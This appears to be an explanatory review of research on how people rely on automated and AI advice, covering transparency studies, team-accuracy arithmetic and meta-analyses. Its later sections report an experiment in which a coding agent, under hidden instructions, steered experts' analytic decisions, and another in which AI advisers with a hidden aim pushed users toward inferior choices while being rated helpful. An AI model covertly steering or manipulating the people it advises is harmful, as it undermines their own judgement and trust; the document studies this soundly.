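Showing reasons did not always help people tell right advice from wrong. The 2024 paper describes a study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people given more transparency rejected fewer of the aid's errors and had a lower *d′*. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, full reasons raised hits from 88% to 92% and lowered *c* from −0.30 to −0.48, without measurably changing *d′*. This is closer to persuading students to accept advice in general than to helping them judge it. Missions with full reasons and missions with the basic display came in random order, which may have kept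 students from developing a routine for using the reasons.

In the second experiment, students used each display for 50 missions in a row. Full reasons brought no clear benefit among students on their first 50 missions, but among those on their last 50, *d′* was higher with full reasons than with the basic display. This supports the prediction that reasons help more with practice, although the comparison involved only about 30 students per display.

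### What confidence ratings changed

In the 2024 experiment, the other students saw whether the aid was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They had learned during training that these labels meant the aid was right 90% and 60% of the time, which was accurate. The lower rating was a useful warning because it came with 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations in each block of 100 missions.

| Aid's confidence | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | *d′* | *c* |
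|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

Students who saw the ratings were more willing to accept advice when the aid's confidence rating was high. But they were no better at telling right advice from wrong at either level of confidence, and overall they did no better than students without ratings. The confidence figures in the second ship experiment did not help either.

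The ratings had much the same effect on acceptance whether or not students could see full reasons. The researchers had hoped that a low rating would prompt students to read the reasons more carefully, which should have made low ratings more useful when students could see the reasons in full.

The ratings may have failed to help partly because students adjusted their cutoffs too little. The formula for the best cutoff in the dot task also works here if *p* is the chance that the recommendation is right. For a somewhat confident recommendation, the best cutoff is about −0.22, almost exactly where the students put theirs. For a highly confident one, it is about −1.22, so their cutoff of −0.53 was far too cautious. If both kinds of error are equally bad, students with this *d′* should have accepted about 98% of the right advice that came with a high rating, though this would mean rejecting only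 about 37% of the wrong advice. This supports the view that people use good aids too little.

The pilots in the icing experiment did benefit from seeing the aid's confidence. As *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out, that aid was right on only 25% of trials when it showed low confidence. Pilots could do well just by rejecting its advice on those trials, and some said they did. The vehicle aid was right 60% of the time when it was only somewhat confident, so rejecting all of that advice would have been a mistake.

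### Whether a recommendation makes people check less

People might examine reasons more carefully if the aid did not also tell them what to choose. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, another saw the aid's final scores, and a third saw the scores and how the aid had calculated them. The table gives the averages for the two groups that saw extra information.

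| | With a recommendation | Without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle | 91% | 86% |
| Judged correctly whether the information was accurate | 93% | 94% |

Students were slightly better at judging the information, by one percentage point, when they had no recommendation. Without one, they also reported a higher workload when they had extra information than when they had none. Both results suggest that people examine information more closely when they have to find the answer themselves. But students chose the right vehicle more often with a recommendation, so removing it to encourage checking would have done more harm than good.

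The extra information clearly improved students' choices only when it came with a recommendation. It may still have helped a little without one, because its benefit did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

Another way to encourage checking is to warn people when their trust is inappropriate. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this by showing some participants a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make them more accurate, but fuller reasons did. On the effort-saving view, this may be because fuller reasons made checking easier and the message did not.

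Reasons may also help only people who can focus on them. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment that measured attention control, the ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore distractions. Fuller reasons improved accuracy only among people with better attention control. That difference is hard to explain if reasons work only by making advice more persuasive. But people already differed in attention control before the experiment, so some other ability that goes with it may be responsible.

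### Used-car prices and explanations that are hard to check

In the vehicle task, the aid's reasons are numbers that people can compare with a map. Many AI systems instead explain their advice in sentences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 study, tested such explanations for multi-modal advice, meaning advice from an AI that used both photographs and written data.

The study recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. They saw the photographs, the car's specifications and the advice of a language model, GPT-5.1, which was right in 75% of cases. Half also saw a written explanation. Separately, half also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

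| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Separate assessments hidden | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate assessments shown | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations increased acceptance of right advice by almost five percentage points, but the paper warns against concluding that people had become better at judging the advice.

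The calculation used for the vehicle task supports the warning. Without explanations, *d′* was only about 0.27. If explanations had merely persuaded people, those who saw them would have overridden about 35% of the wrong advice. They overrode about 38%, which is too close to rule this out. Each group received only about 480 wrong recommendations, so the true effect on overriding could plausibly range from a drop of eight percentage points to a rise of four.

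The separate assessments provide stronger evidence of persuasion, since people who saw them accepted more right advice and also overrode fewer errors. The effect came entirely from advertisements on which the two assessments agreed:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed but were hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Assessments agreed and were shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
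| Assessments disagreed but were hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Assessments disagreed and were shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the assessments agree made people much readier to accept the advice, with *c* falling from about −0.43 to −0.76. It didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong, as *d′* stayed low, at 0.23 without the assessments and 0.17 with them.

The researchers chose the advertisements so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement was not a sign that the advice was right. Participants had no way of knowing this, since they received no feedback. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources often is a good sign. But both of these assessments came from the same model and could share the same mistakes, so they were weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

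The paper suggests that the explanations didn't improve people's judgement because they described how the model had reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. A reader can check whether a car has a dent but can't easily tell whether the dent makes the price too high. The paper also cites an earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who saw how a model worked were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors.

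A similar distraction could explain why people in the vehicle task caught no more errors with fuller reasons. People with the basic display had to work out more of the answer from the map and might find a mistake that way. Fuller reasons let people see the aid's mistake directly, but they may have done less of their own calculation. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, for example, people with a more transparent display used the calculator less. None of these vehicle studies recorded how people divided their attention, so this explanation needs testing.

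### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Two meta-analyses from 2023 reached different conclusions about transparency. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the one by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency had a large benefit for the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium benefit for their speed. It also found that transparency made people depend on automation more. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

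Transparency may still have an effect despite Rajabiyazdi's result, because an average from a few studies with very different results is uncertain. Suppose that ten studies find an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, but their results vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. A simple 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about −0.13 to 0.73. The best estimate would be a modest benefit, but because the interval includes zero, a researcher could not conclude that transparency helps.

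The two analyses probably also differ because they combined different kinds of study. Sargent, Walters and Wickens defined transparency broadly, to include showing the raw data behind the advice, giving confidence ratings and explaining in advance how the algorithm works. As the vehicle experiments show, reasons and confidence ratings can have quite different effects, so an analysis's average depends on how many studies of each kind it includes.

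Studies also differ in the outcomes they measure, and accuracy in accepting and rejecting advice is only one of them. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review, found that people responded to an aid's proposals in only six (35%) of the studies it covered. In other research on transparency, people supervise automation that acts by itself and step in when necessary. Good performance might then mean keeping a process under control, and understanding one recommendation better may do little to help with that.

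Neither average can show whether reasons help people tell right advice from wrong, because accuracy and dependence would also both rise if reasons simply persuaded people to follow a good aid more often. The combined analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues covers fewer studies and only one task, but it is more informative here because it separates hits (accepting right advice) from correct rejections (rejecting wrong advice).

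### Conditions that favour each view

The evidence that reasons help people judge advice is strongest for less reliable aids, whose users have the most reason to reject good advice. A different research group found a pattern similar to the one in the vehicle task. In *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 54 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI's advice was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Some people saw only its prediction. Others also saw the two most important features behind it, such as how often people with the same level of education earned that much. A third group saw the prediction, the features and the AI's confidence.

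In Wang and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasons accepted more right advice when the AI was 60% reliable, with no measurable rise in their acceptance of wrong advice. At 75% and 90% reliability, the reasons made no clear difference. They did not help people reject wrong advice at any level of reliability, although people who also saw the AI's confidence took longer when they correctly rejected advice. Each group had only 18 people, and each person saw two errors from the 90% reliable AI, so the study could easily have missed an effect on how people responded to that AI's errors.

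The effort-saving view explains more when aids are very reliable. The lower rate of correct rejections for the 90% reliable vehicle aid fits this view, though the evidence is weak. The maze experiments support the view more strongly, since reasons helped only when they saved a lot of work.

How easily people can check the reasons seems to matter at least as much as the aid's reliability. The vehicle aid and the car-price model were both right 75% of the time, but reasons clearly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong only in the vehicle task. Vehicle users could compare the aid's numbers with the map and learned after each mission whether it had been right, whereas car buyers had to weigh an argument and never learned whether the model was right. The persuasion view fits the car-price task better, as it does Bansal and colleagues' law-school questions. The vehicle and car-price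 tasks differ in many other ways, so a direct test would need to use a single task and vary how easily people can check the reasons.

Time pressure gives people less chance to check advice. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports another vehicle experiment, in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they were less accurate and reported more workload. Fuller reasons made them more accurate overall but did not offset the effect of the shorter limit. When Gegoff and colleagues allowed a minute, people with fuller reasons still took 13.5 seconds on average to make a correct decision, so a 12-second limit would cut many of those decisions short. On the effort-saving view, people under time pressure will check less, but they will not necessarily accept more advice, because they may fall back on their own first impression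 instead.

How the reasons are displayed affects how much work they save. Fuller reasons sped up decisions in several of the vehicle experiments, and Gegoff and colleagues think this is because their display used symbols and bars, while many earlier displays used text. In the maze experiments, too, a drawn path helped people more than a written one.

Designers can also choose which reasons to show. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests showing the separate assessments only when they disagree, so that agreement does not falsely reassure people. But people in the study ignored disagreement when they saw it, so the paper also proposes telling them what disagreement means for the AI's reliability. This would help only if the AI makes more mistakes when the assessments disagree.

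## Whether more dependence makes the person and the aid perform better together

In several of the vehicle experiments, giving fuller reasons made people more willing to accept every kind of advice. This could raise or lower *team performance*, the quality of the final decisions the person and the aid reach together. Students who followed Caskade's correct turn advice passed the other ship at a safer distance. In the treasure-hunting study, players with the display accepted more advice, but it is unclear whether they also scored higher.

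### What an acceptance rate allows

In a task with two options, a decision can turn out right in two ways. The person can accept a right recommendation or reject a wrong one, since only the right option is then left. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *r* the acceptance rate, and *x* the share of all cases in which the person accepts right advice. The person then accepts wrong advice in *r* − *x* of the cases and rejects it in (1 − *a*) − (*r* − *x*). Adding the two kinds of right decision gives

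team accuracy = *x* + (1 − *a*) − (*r* − *x*) = 1 − *a* − *r* + 2*x*

The value of *x* can't be higher than *a* or *r*. It also can't be lower than *a* + *r* − 1, because once a person has accepted all of the aid's errors, anything else they accept must be right. Putting these limits into the formula gives the range

|*a* + *r* − 1| ≤ team accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *r*|

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same range for aids that are better than chance.

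Persons A and B both accept 84% of the advice from an aid that is right 80% of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 96%, depending on which advice they accept. Out of 100 recommendations, A accepts 72 right ones and rejects 8 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 80%. B accepts 78 right ones and rejects 14 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 92%. The table compares them with someone who also accepts 84% of the advice but can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

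| | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | Accuracy after accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell right from wrong | 12.8 | 3.2 | 70.4% | 80% |
| A | 8 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 2 | 14 | 92% | 80% |

Accepting all of the aid's advice would help the first person, make no difference to A and lower B's performance by 12 percentage points. A has some ability to judge advice, with a *d′* of about 1, but only enough to match the aid working alone.

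For someone who can't tell right advice from wrong, the expected accuracy is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

With this aid, each extra percentage point of acceptance raises accuracy by 0.6 points, up to 80%. More acceptance therefore helps when the aid is better than the person and the person can't spot its errors. It does harm when most of the recommendations the person rejects are wrong. Someone who ignores the aid and is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the aid's, will still agree with it in about 74% of cases. If that person accepted every recommendation, their accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%.

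The possible range also depends on the acceptance rate. For an 80% accurate aid, it is:

| Acceptance rate | Lowest team accuracy | Highest team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

As acceptance approaches 100%, the best possible result falls to the aid's own accuracy, because a person who almost never overrules an aid can't do much better or worse than it. Too little acceptance also keeps the team from beating the aid. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the team can do so only if the acceptance rate *r* is greater than 2*a* − 1. That threshold is 60% for this aid and 90% for one that is right 95% of the time, so a person can overrule a very good aid only occasionally if the team is to beat it.

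An improvement in accuracy doesn't show whether dependence rose or fell. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an aid is right 70% of the time, and a person who can't judge its advice accepts half of it and gets 50% of decisions right. One explanation leads the person to accept only 30% of the advice, all of it right. Another leads them to accept 90%, including every error. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but the person would get 70% by accepting all the advice.

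Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, discuss an aid that is right in two thirds of cases. If a person accepts 90% of its advice, overruling the other 10% can change accuracy by at most 10 points in either direction, so the range is 56.7% to 76.7%. The paper gives a wider range, which is impossible with two options. Jakubik and colleagues expected people to score near the middle of the range. With 66.7% acceptance the middle is 66.7%, but someone who couldn't tell right advice from wrong would score only about 55.6%.

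In a pilot study by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 people used a decision aid for 12 decisions about whether to lend money. People who saw the predicted financial result of each choice tended to accept more advice, especially wrong advice, than people who saw no explanation or a list of important features. They also tended to be worse at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary.

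### When there are more than two options

With more options, rejecting a wrong recommendation doesn't guarantee a right answer. If *q* is the share of rejected errors that the person replaces with the right answer, then

team accuracy = right advice accepted + *q* × wrong advice rejected

Suppose A and B have four options and, after rejecting a wrong recommendation, guess among the other three, so *q* is one third. A's accuracy falls from 80% to about 75%, which is worse than accepting everything, and B's falls from 92% to about 83%. Accuracy at an 84% acceptance rate can still range from 64% to 96%, but to get near 96%, a person now needs to find right answers as well as spot wrong ones.

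People who reject a wrong suggestion can still find it difficult to reach the right answer. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient in only about half of the cases where they rejected a wrong suggestion.

### A team that did worse than its aid

In 2023, *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reported an experiment in which 126 participants each steered a ship on a screen with six other ships. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. Participants made between 5 and 35 moves, watched how the other ships responded, and then named the hostile ship and its behaviour, which gave 12 possible answers. About a quarter of all the ships' moves were random, so a single suspicious move was weak evidence.

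Participants did eight rounds alone and then 16 with an aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship from the sixth move onwards. They were right about half the time alone and 75% of the time with the aid. The aid was right 87% of the time, so they would have found the hostile ship more often by always choosing the one it highlighted.

They accepted 71% of the aid's wrong recommendations, even though their overall acceptance rate matched its 87% accuracy. Over 100 rounds, these figures imply that they accepted about nine of the aid's 13 errors and rejected about nine of its 87 right recommendations. They gave up about nine right answers to avoid about four wrong ones, and some of the ships they chose in place of those four were probably wrong too.

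Part of the shortfall may have come from misjudging the ship's behaviour rather than from rejecting advice. The article describes the 75% in one place as the share of rounds in which participants got both the ship and its behaviour right, and in another as the share in which they chose the right ship. When they chose the right ship, they also named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. If the 75% counts both, they chose the right ship in about 81% of rounds, and misjudging the behaviour accounts for nearly half of the gap between them and the aid.

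The aid's accuracy depended on how many moves people made. In simulations, it rose with each move and levelled off at about 94% after about 24. Participants made about 20 moves per round without the aid and 16 with it. Those who made more moves tended to be more accurate, so some teams might have gained more from gathering evidence for longer than from accepting more advice.

Half of the participants also saw the reason for the highlighting, as a count of how many recent moves fitted hunting or shadowing. They paused when the message first appeared, which suggests that they read it, and they gave the aid higher trust ratings (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0). But they were not measurably more accurate, and their acceptance rate was almost the same. They accepted 74% of wrong advice, compared with 68% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may have been able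 to recognise the behaviour themselves once they knew which ship to watch, or tracking the ships may have left them little attention for the message.

The researchers hoped that working with the aid would teach people what to look for. But when the researchers removed the aid for the last two rounds, participants did worse than at the start. Two rounds are too few to measure anyone's skill precisely, but there was no sign that people had learned the task.

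### How often combinations beat the better partner

The same result is common, with the person and the aid together doing better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a gap in standard deviations so that researchers can compare different tasks. They call it *augmentation* when the combination beats the person alone, and *synergy* when it beats both the person and the AI.

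| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| – where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| – in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks of creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 |

The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 results, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing the AI's explanations or confidence did not significantly change either synergy or augmentation.

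Where the AI was better, people who accepted everything would have had an average of zero instead of −0.54. This is strong evidence that people use good aids too little, at least when all errors count equally. It also fits a puzzle that Guo and colleagues point out. When a team does better than the person alone but no better than the aid alone, the person seems to have relied on the aid too little, yet researchers who count individual errors often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice. Both happened in the hostile-ship experiment.

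The same advice to accept more would do harm where people are better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same design for several tasks:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Accepting all of the AI's answers would have raised accuracy by four percentage points on the reviews and lowered it by 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways. For example, people's errors may have overlapped less with the AI's on the birds.

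These averages apply to the ways of working that researchers chose to test. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

An update with newer AI systems found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below the better partner, or 0.20 below with outliers removed. The agents may have missed or misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

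In the update, AI systems that gave explanations improved people's performance, compared with working unaided, more than those that didn't. As in the 2023 meta-analyses, this gain could come from persuasion as well as better judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this and their other comparisons between kinds of study as exploratory.

### Whether the experiments gave people a chance to learn

The average result may be worse than what people could achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the papers included feedback on which answers were right.

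| Studies | Average synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | +0.12 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 |

Only the loss with explanations but no feedback was clearly different from zero. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from just 24 results, and its plausible range is −0.18 to +0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the contrast between the vehicle experiments and the used-car experiment, which gave no feedback.

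Feedback also can't help if nothing in a case shows whether the advice is good. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies that had published data for each decision. People learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signs.

### Talking with an AI instead of judging its advice

With one-way advice, people can improve their results only by choosing well between the aid's answer and another. In a conversation, they can also ask questions, supply missing facts or challenge a step in the argument. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Both models are much weaker than current ones.

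People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and talking to Llama raised it by 16. People who copied Llama would have done worse than on their own, so accepting more of its answers can't explain the 16-point gain. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

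Everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, but a further analysis that accounted for practice and fatigue gave similar results.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to the data of Bansal and colleagues, whose participants saw an AI's answer but could not discuss it. Nearly all the gains in that data came from people following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the original finding that teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone held for the beer and book reviews but not for the law-school questions.

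The comparison shows that a team can gain from a weak AI without accepting many of its answers. It can't show that conversation alone caused the difference, because the two datasets involved different people, tasks and AI systems.

### Rare errors that an average hides

Most of these results weight every error equally, but the person and the aid can become more accurate on average and still do more harm. Suppose a person handles 1,000 cases, of which 10 are emergencies. An error does 1 unit of harm in a routine case and 100 units in an emergency.

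| | Routine errors (of 990) | Emergency errors (of 10) | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the aid | 59 | 1 | 94% | 159 |
| Accepts everything from the aid | 15 | 5 | 98% | 515 |

Accepting all of the aid's advice removes two thirds of the errors but more than triples the total harm from errors. It would reduce the harm only if an emergency error were less than 11 times as harmful as a routine one. A short experiment could easily miss this problem, because if 1% of cases are emergencies, a random sample of 40 cases has about a two in three chance of containing none.

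Dependence can also leave people less able to take over when the aid stops working. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that a taller tree has further to fall. In this account, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the account in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

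The evidence comes mainly from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. The average was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked and −0.34 for performance after it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29. The awareness measure included errors such as following wrong advice.

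The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that made this change, the average correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. The second figure is weak evidence because only two of the six, including the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, appear to have tested people after a breakdown. The correlations also show only the direction of an effect, so an aid that made people slightly worse after a breakdown could produce the same correlation of −1 as one that left them helpless.

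Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off in expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator, and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that features of the simulation and its measures made the study a poor test. The operators' experience may have protected them, since most of the earlier experiments used students. However, three of those 18 experiments used experts, and the meta-analysis found no sign that the trade-off differed for them.

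## Dependence on AI agents when no answer is known to be right

Researchers can calculate team accuracy only if they know which decisions were right, and for many expert decisions nobody knows. For example, an analyst studying whether an advisory service has made farms more productive can measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. If the service raises yield per hectare by 6% and costs per hectare by 5%, productivity rises by 6% on the first measure and by about 1% on the second. Both measures are defensible, but the choice between them determines whether the service continues if the farmers will pay for it only when productivity rises by at least 3%.

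Many analysts now work with AI agents, which write and run code as well as give advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. If the agent suggests yield per hectare as the measure and the analyst agrees, this isn't overreliance in the usual sense, because the advice isn't wrong. It also isn't a clear case of automation bias, because no other instrument contradicts the agent.

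The usual measures of reliance also fail when no answer is known to be right. *d′* can be calculated only if some recommendations are right and others are wrong. The framework of Guo and colleagues divides losses by the most anyone could gain from choosing case by case. If both options are equally good, that gain is zero and the result is undefined. An acceptance rate can be calculated without knowing the right answer, but it also counts analysts who would have chosen yield per hectare without the agent's recommendation.

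### A coin flip for each decision

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a trial, run by Anthropic, that avoids this problem. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate the effect of something, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. Participants worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to estimate the service's effect and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

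The task contained five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
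| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, called its *lean*. Participants did not know this. According to the German news article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option but to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

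An invented example shows why the coin flip measures influence. Suppose that 70% of analysts prefer yield per hectare when they work alone.

| | Choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it | Choose yield per hectare when the agent favours the other measure | Difference | Agree with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has no influence | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 50% |
| Agent has some influence | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 75% |

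Each analyst gets a lean at random, so the two groups should start with similar preferences. Any difference between their choices, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the lean. If the agent had no influence, people would agree with it half the time, however strongly they preferred one option. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer or collect an initial answer from each person.

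### What the lean changed

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The agent was equally likely to lean toward either option, so participants shown opposite leans differed by 72 percentage points in how often they chose a given option (twice the agreement rate minus 100%). If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the agent's lean determined about 72% of these decisions. The other 28% would have been the same whichever way the agent leaned, and half of them matched its lean by chance, which brings total agreement to 86%.

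The researchers registered four effects to estimate:

| Effect of the agent's lean | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the favoured option on the analytical decisions | 72 points | < .001 |
| Switching from a side already taken | 53 points | < .001 |
| Making the favoured final recommendation | 17 points | .069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | .110 |

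When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The rate was much lower in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, where people who disagreed with an AI adopted its correct advice 34% of the time. Those people usually saw only a recommendation, while the participants here worked with an agent that gave reasons for its choice and wrote the code. The participants here may also not have been strongly committed to their first choice, since either option was acceptable.

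The effect on the final recommendation is uncertain. If the lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time (*p* = .069). The 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +35 points, so the true effect could be negligible or substantial.

But the agent may have influenced the recommendation much earlier, without arguing for it directly. By the end, participants had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, and that estimate depended on the four analytical decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

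### Persuaded, or going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded participants or they simply went along with it. When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. This is consistent with persuasion, and taking a colleague's good argument seriously is a normal part of expert work. But people who had gone along without much thought might also have borrowed the agent's arguments when asked for reasons.

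Other results look more like participants going along with the agent. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. On 77%, the agent stated a preference before the participant had taken a side. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay close to a first suggestion, and reports the researchers' comment that many participants probably had no opinion yet. Seeing the agent's preference may have kept them from noticing that they were undecided, much as AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in the film-question experiments.

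Accepting the agent's choice can also be a reasonable way to save effort. If both options are equally good, people lose nothing by accepting it, so the rule for when checking is worth the effort predicts that they won't check at all. The rule doesn't easily explain why people who already had a view gave it up so often, unless disagreeing with the agent took more effort than agreeing.

The trial can't show how much of the agent's influence came from its arguments, because the coin flip decided only which side the agent argued for. An agent that picked a measure and wrote the code for it without comment might have had nearly as much influence. If persuasion was the cause, there must also be a reason people found the arguments for either option about equally convincing. The most likely reason is that they usually heard only one set. The researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making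 the case for only one option", and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their justifications, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. None of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent's position. The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it may seem, because people justifying a statistical method normally give reasons for it without saying where they heard them. Participants who always followed the agent's lean were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

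Hidden influence also works when one option really is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by as much as 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. Those advisers were working against their users, whereas the coding agent had been told to be honest, so the experiment provides little evidence of how far honest argument alone could push people towards a bad choice.

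### How far the trial generalises

Participants did one task with synthetic data in a single session of about an hour. They knew the statistical methods but not the farming context, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. An analyst who has worked with a cooperative for ten years may know why its board cares about costs more than yield, and would probably be harder to sway. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which matters little for the 72-point effect but calls for more caution about the 17-point effect.

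The agent's instructions to take a side were artificial too, although agents without such instructions also tend to favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without these instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations, so random choices would produce any particular one in about 3% of runs.

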